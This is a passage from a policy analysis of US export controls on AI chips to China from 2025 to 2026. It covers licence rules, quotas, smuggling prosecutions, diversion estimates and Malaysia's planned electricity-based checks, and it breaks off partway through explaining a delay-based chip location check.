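So the rule relied on a country's chips being spread among several owners, or on the other conditions it attached to exports. CSIS calculates that 790 million TPP would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of the newer GB300s, which is the same amount of compute either way. But the quota would have become tighter in practice, because the leading developers were adding more compute every year and the country would have fallen further behind them.

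### Arguments over the quotas

The Biden administration argued that AI would soon help people develop weapons and attack computer networks, and that the largest clusters should therefore be in the United States and close allies. It also wanted other countries to use American technology. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this goal as ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

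Officials were particularly worried about Chinese companies getting compute through third countries. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a podcast recorded when the rule came out, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research institute RAND, said BIS had too few staff to search for diverted chips without knowing where all the data centres were. A quota would have forced exporters to supply that information. Lennart Heim, also of RAND, said the rule might even reduce paperwork, since Microsoft would need one authorisation instead of a licence for every shipment to countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

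Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would do nothing for American security, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The company argued that the United States wins by innovating and sharing its technology, and that bureaucracy would squander the country's lead. Nvidia had sales to lose, but Rhodium Group, which had less at stake, was also critical. It thought that some of the caps and ratios defied market logic and might soon become obsolete.

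The strongest foreign objections came from Europe. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so the rule would have treated a data centre in Warsaw differently from one in Berlin, although Poland and Germany share a single market. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission said it was concerned and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent being excluded after closely supporting American security policy.

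Malaysia stood to lose most from the quotas. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, reports that Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half of it suited to Nvidia's newest chips. Half of 3.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s, 24 times the quota, at the 1,470 watts per chip that CoreWeave's accounts imply. American cloud companies could have supplied part of the difference, but they also faced limits. CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably take the company over its 7% limit.

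CSIS also worried about how countries would react in the long run. Some might jointly develop a less advanced alternative that did not depend on Washington. Others might turn to open models, which anyone can download, because the rule restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones. China publishes many of the best open models, so a rule meant to contain it could increase its influence. But a few countries would have been better off. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had previously needed a licence for any controlled chip, could now use the small-order exemption. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) counted Microsoft, Google and Amazon among the winners.

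In May 2025 BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS also promised to formally rescind the rule and replace it. Since exporters never had to comply, no evidence shows whether the quotas would have reduced diversion or simply moved data centres to other countries.

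### From the H20 to the H200

Meanwhile the Trump administration had tightened the rules for China. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with comparable memory or link speeds. The H20 was slow enough to pass the 2023 tests, but officials now said it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock and orders it could not use elsewhere.

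The government changed its mind within months. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it they would grant the licences. In August Trump said he had asked for 20% of the revenue from H20 sales in China and settled for 15%. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia's H20 sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, so a 15% share would be about $7.5 million.

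On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. This time the government planned to collect its share as an import tariff, which was possible because the chips would pass through the United States from Taiwan for testing before going to China. That may answer the constitutional objection, although the seller pays much the same either way.

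### The rule of 15 January 2026

BIS set out the conditions five weeks later in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Its default had been to refuse licences to send such chips to China. Under the new policy, it would consider each application on its merits if the exporter certified a list of facts. Exporters still need a licence, which BIS can refuse.

To meet the first condition, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

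| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the TPP ceiling is just above the MI325X's TPP. The memory test fills a gap in the 2023 rule, which did not limit memory speed and so let Nvidia give the H20 faster memory than the H100. Performance density no longer matters for this purpose.

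The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes refusal for shipments of the same chips to China from a third country, or to a Chinese company's data centre outside China. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s at a data centre in Shanghai than at one in Frankfurt.

The exporter must also show that American customers have enough chips. It must not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. Taken literally, Nvidia would find this condition very hard to meet because it cannot make enough chips for all its customers. How strict the condition is in practice depends largely on what counts as a normal lead time, which the rule does not define.

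The exporter must also certify that making chips for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce equally or more advanced chips for American users. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so the two can compete for the same production lines. This clause does not mention memory, which was the worse shortage in 2026. But if memory used in Chinese orders delayed American ones, the first certification would be false.

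An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and may not own any part of the companies involved or earn anything from the sale beyond its fee. It checks the chips' TPP, memory and link speeds, and may test a sample from each batch rather than every chip. Testing should prevent a seller from shipping a faster chip than it declared, but it does not address what happens to the chips in China.

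The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use, and that nobody on the Entity List is a party to the sale or will get remote access to the chips. It must describe the buyer's security measures and know-your-customer checks, and list any remote users who are based in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose parent company is. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out chips and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, so it would probably have to change that policy to comply. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but the exporter gets most of this information from the buyer.

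### How the 50% cap works

The rule caps the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau at 50% of the TPP of the same product shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment there to the date of the licence application. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes the limit in terms of shipments instead of TPP, but the result is the same for identical chips.

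Suppose a chipmaker has a product with the H200's TPP and applies for licences on three dates. The sales figures are invented.

| Application | Shipped for US use since launch | Cap for China | Already exported to China | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 600,000 | 300,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| July | 800,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Following January | 820,000 | 410,000 | 400,000 | 10,000 |

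In January the company can export 300,000 chips, or 4.74 billion TPP. That is six times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland over three years. By July the company has sold another 200,000 chips in the United States, which raises the cap by 100,000. American buyers then switch to a newer model and buy only 20,000 more of the old one, so the cap barely rises.

The company can therefore sell one chip in China for every two it sells for use in the United States. The total has no upper limit, but China can receive at most a third of the chips sold to the two countries combined. The formula favours older products that have sold well, such as the H200, which had been on sale since 2024. A chip designed only for China, such as the H20, would have a cap of zero because it had no US sales.

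The regulation does not specify how to count chips that BIS has licensed but the exporter has not yet shipped. An exporter that left them out could use the same remaining allowance for several applications at once. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since neither Nvidia nor AMD publishes its US sales of each chip.

### What BIS approved and what arrived

Licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the 2018 law to publish those for AI chip exports to China. The records run from December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026). Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive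 AI chip exports to China* gives the quantities for some of the largest buyers. The last column assumes that the chips were H200s and MI325Xs.

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | From Nvidia | From AMD | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | about 75,000 | about 174,000 |
| ByteDance | about 75,000 | about 75,000 | about 174,000 |
| DiDi | 24,780 | 75,000 | about 124,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed | 75,000 |

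The January rule does not limit how many chips each buyer can have, but the repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that officials or sellers were applying such a limit. AMD's three approvals in the table total about 225,000 chips. To export them all under the 50% cap, AMD would need to have shipped at least 450,000 of the same chips to American users.

BIS also approved 43,000 chips for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which together account for about 31% of the approved chips, are all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to China's military, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the risks, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The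 department replied that it was following the January rule, with its added security requirements. The two positions can both be true, because the rule excludes companies that are on BIS's own Entity List or meet BIS's definition of a military user, and the Pentagon's list is separate.

Almost none of these chips reached China. The records list the orders as "not shipped", and none had arrived by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. It still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the quarter to October (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*), only about 2% of its revenue.

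One reason is that the Chinese government had been discouraging its companies from buying foreign AI chips. In July 2025, soon after the United States agreed to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had "backdoors". In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, news agencies reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres.

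Beijing was less consistent about the H200. In January 2026 customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that the chip could not enter China. Later that month, according to news reports, the government gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional permission to buy more than 400,000 in total. Nvidia told investors in February that it still did not know whether China would let any in. Sales also needed approval from Washington, whose policy was not settled either.

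### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have tried to write stricter limits into law. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Technology companies complained that it would restrict competition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025). The Senate had attached the act to the annual defence bill, but the final version left it out after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The certification of US supply in the January 2026 rule serves a similar purpose, but BIS can change that rule whenever it likes.

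As originally written, the AI OVERWATCH Act would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China, and Congress could have blocked a licence by passing a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, as Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Because the president can veto a joint resolution, Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he supported.

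Lawmakers later turned the bill into a direct ban, but accounts of the revised text differ. Eastland says it would block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Under the version Eastland describes, BIS could presumably still license the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell.

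By 4 December 2026 the bill had not become law. People who spoke to Eastland said the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed the day before to include it in the final defence bill, the last such approval it needed. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On the same day the committee questioned Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated as chief executive 11 days after he resigned. Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks, the sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, reminded him that he had once called the act "detrimental" to the United States, but Huang said he did not recall this.

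### Sell or deny

People who want to deny China advanced chips believe that its AI developers lack compute more than anything else. They see little benefit in selling, because they believe China will build its own chip industry anyway. Hyperdimensional's *Diffusion Confusion* makes this argument and concludes that looser controls would only help the Chinese effort.

Supporters of chip sales to China think the United States gains more from China's dependence. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that Chinese developers should get "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that export controls mostly hurt Nvidia and help its Chinese rival Huawei. In May 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

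China has far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had about 1 million H100-equivalents from official purchases at the end of 2025, or 5% of the world total. Including the highest estimate of smuggled chips would raise that share to about 13%. Chinese companies use more compute than they own because they also rent chips abroad. Part of the gap may come from lower spending, but the licence applications suggest that money was not the main obstacle. Companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips, more than three times the total from official purchases. Some buyers may have padded their requests, as buyers often do in a shortage, but the controls, and later Beijing's own restrictions, probably kept out many chips that Chinese companies would have paid for.

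Chinese factories could not quickly fill the gap. Kessler testified in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Its best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had about four-fifths of the H100's TPP, so 200,000 would be about 160,000 H100-equivalents. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved would have added more than five times as much. But Huawei was expanding fast, and the press reported in September 2025 that it planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, or about 480,000 H100-equivalents. If it met that target, American sales would still matter a lot to Chinese developers, but less each year.

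Beijing's behaviour counts against the dependence argument. The United States offered the H20 and then the H200, and each time the Chinese government held its companies back from buying the chips, apparently to protect domestic chipmakers. Selling chips can't create dependence if the Chinese government won't let companies buy them. Beijing was also willing to accept a shortage for a while, so its leaders may consider the controls less harmful to China than American supporters of the controls assume.

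Chinese developers have mostly said that chips hold them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. They may have wanted to excuse weaker results or encourage Washington to relax its rules, but Lin's complaint is specific and fits the chip counts.

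Tencent gave a different account in May 2025, when its president told investors it had enough good chips to train several more generations of models. That November, Tencent said it had invested less than planned because it could not get enough chips. A company can apparently have enough chips to train its next model but too few to serve its customers. No export limit proposed so far would reliably keep a determined company from getting as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

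## How hidden and scattered purchases are found, 2024 to 2026

Two thousand AI chips fit into about 250 servers, few enough to go unnoticed among ordinary sales. A buyer that wants more can spread its orders over several companies. Investigators mostly work from paperwork, looking for two records that should match but don't. They seldom catch controlled chips on their way to China.

### Records that ought to agree

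A sale of AI chips leaves records with many organisations. Each kind of record can point to diversion, but any mismatch could also have an innocent explanation.

| Record | Who holds it | Mismatch that suggests diversion | Innocent cause of the same mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and payments | Chipmakers, server makers, resellers, banks | A tiny company places a huge order, or its money comes from an unexpected country | A start-up has just raised money, or a foreign parent pays the bills |
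| Ownership | Company registers, banks, the buyer | Several buyers turn out to have one owner, or a parent in a restricted country | Groups set up separate companies for tax or borrowing |
| Shipping | Carriers, freight agents, customs | One country records an import that the other never recorded as an export | Customs offices classify goods in transit differently |
| Installation | Data centre operators, installers | Fewer machines are running than the seller delivered | The building is late |
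| Electricity | Power companies, data centre operators | The site uses too little power for the chips it declared | The chips are idle or still in boxes |
| Repairs and software support | Chipmakers, server makers | A request concerns a chip that should be in another country, or a large fleet never produces any requests | The owner moved the chip legally, or another firm does the repairs |

Nvidia knows its own orders and the Malaysian power company knows a data centre's electricity bill, but neither has the other's information. *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called on Nvidia to be open about which companies buy its chips. He said Malaysia needed this to enforce its rules effectively.

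A supplier can check an order, a payment or an owner before shipping, when it can still stop the shipment. Electricity and repair records exist only after delivery, so they can show that chips are missing but cannot recover them.

Repair requests are unusually precise evidence because they normally include a serial number. A lack of requests is informative only for a large fleet. If 2% of chips need service each year (an assumed rate), 10,000 chips should produce about 200 requests, and a year without any would be very unlikely. A fleet of 50 would average one request a year and would have none by chance in about 37% of years.

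CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the US government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved carriers, which would issue digital waybills and report to BIS. This would make it harder to forge the papers for a first shipment, but would probably help less with chips that are delivered to the right place and then moved elsewhere a few months later.

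### The prosecutions

American prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

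The paperwork hid where the chips were going, but the payments did not match it. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, received more than $50 million by wire transfer from China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the US attorney in the case called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets. A supplier that had checked the company's finances would have had good reason to ask who was really buying the chips.

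Federal authorities also detained some of the goods and seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, face charges. Prosecutors allege that Yuan discussed giving officials false information about the customer to get a detained shipment released. Hsu faces up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

A much larger case followed on 19 March 2026, when prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. Liaw co-founded the server maker Supermicro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, claiming to be the end user. It also alleges that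 at least $510 million worth went to China without a licence between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang was still a fugitive when the indictment became public.

The manufacturer audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department also carried out an inspection known as an end-use check. Prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared false evidence for both. Security cameras recorded some of the preparations, and prosecutors also cite messages between the defendants. The department does not explain what first made investigators suspicious.

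Even a perfect audit in August 2025 would have come three months after the alleged shipments. A warehouse visit is also weak evidence, because it shows that equipment is present but not that it works or is what the manufacturer sold. Inspectors learn more by choosing machines at random, switching them on and comparing their serial numbers with the manufacturer's records. Smugglers had already deceived inspectors who gave notice of their visits, according to a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which Gregory Allen cites in written testimony to a House committee.

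On 1 October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) says he faces three counts over servers worth more than $300 million. Prosecutors allege that he and others sent the servers to China through third countries in 2023 and 2024 and gave the manufacturers false documents about where the servers were going. Nvidia said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, but did not describe its part in this one.

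One of Lui's alleged orders gives a useful price. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that he paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100s. With the usual eight chips in each server,

$7,600,000 ÷ (27 × 8) ≈ $35,000 per chip, including the server

At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. If the chips reached China in 2023 and 2024, they could have run for about two years before the arrest.

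In the Supermicro case, a supplier might have noticed how much power the servers would need. At the same price, a $2.5 billion order would buy roughly 71,000 H100s, which would need more than 100 megawatts at CoreWeave's 1,470 watts per chip. This is only a rough guide because the real orders included other chips. A company that says it will use that many servers itself must have a site with enough power to run them, and a supplier can ask to see it.

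Smaller cases have also reached the courts. In Tampa, Florida, prosecutors say a company registered as an estate agent received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, according to Dennis. They accuse the group behind it of exporting 400 A100s, and agents stopped a further 50 H200s. Later in March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN, in *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us". This is encouraging, but most buyers get their servers from other companies. Taiwan charged nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

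Dennis counts eleven people charged in four American cases since November 2025, over about $974 million in chips and servers. That total adds the value of goods in three cases to the value of payments in the Tampa case, and it leaves out the Thai case. Most of it is based on allegations that no jury has tested.

### Estimates of the total

$974 million would buy roughly 28,000 H100s at about $35,000 each. Most smuggled chips never appear in a court case, so researchers have tried to use other evidence to estimate how many are smuggled.

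CNAS (2023), a report by the Center for a New American Security, guessed that hundreds, or possibly a few thousand, controlled chips would reach China that year. Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. In 2024, The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of a deal worth more than $100 million.

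CNAS's next estimate, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, was far higher. It came from a probabilistic model, which gives each uncertain input a range instead of a single value. The inputs came from press reports and other public data that might be wrong. CNAS (2025) also examined online advertisements and found that sellers who stated their stock offered an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied about 100,000 H100s in all. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers may advertise the same chips, and some may not have any.

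Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) examined both the diversion of chips from the legal supply chain and their resale. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Epoch then allowed for undetected smuggling.

| Estimate | Period | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds, possibly low thousands of chips | None given |
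| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | About 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Up to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 660,000 |

CNAS counted chips in a single year, while Epoch counted compute accumulated by the end of the next. Newer chips also count as more than one H100-equivalent each. The table therefore does not show that smuggling more than quadrupled in a year.

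Epoch's lower limit has the firmest evidence, though it relies partly on unproven allegations. The gap between that limit and 1.6 million depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which is very hard to know. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would provide about a third of China's compute. The 28,000 chips in the prosecutions would be only about 4% of that median estimate, or somewhat more after allowing for newer models, so the court cases alone would greatly understate the scale of smuggling.

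Customs records provide a partly independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of trade between the two countries. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is enough to buy about 91,000 H100s with their servers.

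The Chinese figure is informative because the American restrictions are not Chinese law, so importers in China had less reason to hide the goods from their own customs officers. But the two countries may treat goods in transit differently, and the customs category for servers includes many machines without AI chips. Epoch says only that the pattern is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. The servers cannot be identified from the records, which cover a single route.

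### Tracing the owner

A buyer can also scatter its purchases without forging documents. If one person controls four companies that each order 500 H100s, that person is buying 2,000 chips. As with work split among cloud providers, officials can see the total only by adding up orders by beneficial owner.

Hidden purchases are hard to trace by name. The Justice Department's announcements list other names for both Hsu and Lui, so a search for exact matches would treat each man as two people. Registration numbers and birth dates work better, but many company registers do not record the ultimate owner.

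The headquarters test for AI chips already covers a Chinese company's subsidiaries anywhere in the world, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, but it works only if the exporter knows who the parent is. BIS published warning signs of diversion in May 2025. Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* says the agency expects strict screening from data centre operators as well as exporters.

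The Entity List had a wider gap because it restricted the companies it named but not their legally separate subsidiaries. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that these parties' stakes are added together. If one listed company owns 30% of a buyer and another owns 20%, the rule covers the buyer.

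The test also works down a chain of companies, with some odd results.

| Listed company's share of a holding company | Holding company's share of the buyer | Listed company's indirect share of the buyer | Does the rule cover the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 30% | Yes |
| 40% | 100% | 40% | No |

In the first row, the holding company meets the 50% threshold, so it is restricted too, and its own 50% stake in the buyer makes the buyer restricted. In the second, the holding company falls below the threshold, so the rule does not cover the buyer, even though the listed company's indirect stake is larger than in the first row. Control alone does not trigger the rule, so a listed company could appoint most of a buyer's directors and own 49% of it without the rule automatically applying.

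BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, which in return suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 without changing the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) adds that exporters must still resolve doubts about a customer's ownership in the meantime. The rule on hidden owners has become a bargaining chip, so exporters can't be sure from one trade truce to the next whether they will have to follow it.

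The suspension has a limited effect on AI chips because the headquarters test still applies. It matters more for a joint venture in which several listed companies hold minority stakes and none is the parent.

### Malaysia's plan to compare chips with electricity

Malaysia has had its own export controls on American AI chips since July 2025. On 12 November 2026 Johari said the government would also require data centres to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* reports that he acknowledged some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported chips and later re-exported them. Of 117 approved data centre projects, 55 had begun operating.

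The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that the disclosure will cover only chips subject to US export controls and that ministers expect to introduce the bill in 2027. An analyst quoted there says colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the chips in their buildings, and that most have signed confidentiality agreements with their customers.

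Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the chip's rated power as 700 watts, or 7 megawatts for all of them. The rest of each server needs power too. At 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server,

1,250 × 10.2 kW = 12.75 megawatts

This is the most power the servers should draw. Their average load depends on how heavily they are used, and cooling the building takes additional power. The assumptions below are plausible, but a real site could differ from them.

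| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average draw as a share of the maximum | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Multiplier for cooling and other building loads | 1.2 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| Expected load (megawatts) | 7.7 | 12.0 | 17.2 |

An official who knows only the number of chips can't call a reading suspicious until it falls below 7.7 megawatts, because an honest site might use that little. At a site that otherwise matches the middle column, the load falls that far only when

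1 − 7.65 ÷ 12.05 ≈ 37%

of the chips are missing, or about 3,700 of them. At a site that matches the high column, about 5,600 would have to be missing. A shortfall of 3,700 H100s comes to about 58 million TPP, nearly five times the threshold in the US rule of November 2026.

If the operator also disclosed its server models, its cooling load and how busy the machines were, officials might predict the load more accurately, to within 10%. They could then detect a shortfall of about 1,000 chips at a typical site, and about 1,800 at a site whose normal load was 10% above the prediction. Even 1,000 H100s exceed the US threshold.

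The law's details could weaken the check further. Tom's Hardware presumes that operators will report rated power, which does not show what is running. If a site also has chips that it does not have to declare, their electricity use may hide a shortfall among the declared ones. New chips may sit in storage for months, so officials would need installation dates before treating a low reading as evidence. The minister has not said whether operators must provide serial numbers or accept inspections, which could settle most of these doubts.

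Malaysia also plans to charge operators for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. A company that books 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for the other 50. The main purpose is to stop companies from holding capacity they won't need for years. The charge would also make it expensive to keep a half-empty building for appearances.

### Why most alarms are false

Since most buyers are honest, even a fairly accurate check can flag more honest buyers than dishonest ones. For example, officials might screen 1,000 buyers with a check that flags 80% of those diverting chips and 5% of the others.

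| Buyers diverting chips | Correctly flagged | Falsely flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 1,000 | 40 | about 48 | 46% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 1 or 2 | about 50 | 3% |

In the middle row, three out of four flagged buyers have done nothing wrong. An official who refused every flagged order would stop 16 dishonest buyers and miss four, while turning away 49 honest ones.

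If officials apply a second check of the same accuracy to the 65 flagged buyers, about 13 diverters and two or three honest buyers remain. But this works only if the two checks go wrong for different reasons. A construction delay causes both a missing installation record and a low electricity reading, so the second adds little to the first. A bank transfer from an unexpected country is stronger evidence because construction delays do not cause it.

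False alarms are easier to handle in Malaysia, which has 55 operating data centres. A 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about three sites, and officials could visit them all in a few weeks. The electricity check is therefore useful as a cheap first check, despite its poor precision.

### Inspectors and informants

Someone has to follow up each alarm. If two officers need a week for each of the 65 flagged buyers in the example, the visits take 130 officer-weeks, or roughly three full-time jobs. Screening 10,000 buyers would take about 30 people, not counting work on criminal cases. Many visits would also need another government's consent.

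Several critics think BIS is too small for this work. Jimmy Goodrich complained about its staffing in 2025, Dennis describes it as thinly funded, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that wants tighter chip controls, says on a campaign page that BIS lacks the resources to stop smuggling. The criticism is plausible given the gap between the prosecutions and Epoch's estimate. But more inspectors would not be enough if they kept making announced visits to warehouses to look at boxes.

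A report from one insider can be more useful than many inspections. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say company executives, brokers and a logistics firm all handled parts of the alleged scheme, so quite a few people might have noticed something. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay such people to come forward. Under the terms described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, or $1 million to $3 million from a fine of $10 million. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting site and 60 days to open an investigation after a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff who lawfully reported violations.

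Because the reward depends on fines the government collects, it would be largest when the offender is a big company with money. An employee of a shell company with no assets might get nothing, however valuable the information. The deadlines would add to BIS's workload, and rewards tend to attract weak tips as well as good ones. The bill would pay for the scheme from export control fines.

The bill still needed House approval after the Senate vote. Eastland did not name the bill among the three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to put into the annual defence bill.

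## Verifying where a chip is, 2025 to 2026

The Chip Security Act, one of the three measures that congressional leaders agreed to put into the defence bill, would require some way of checking where exported AI chips are after delivery. An inspector can do this in person, but the act's supporters mostly have in mind a cheaper method, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

### How a delay check works

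The check needs a landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place.

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and records the time.
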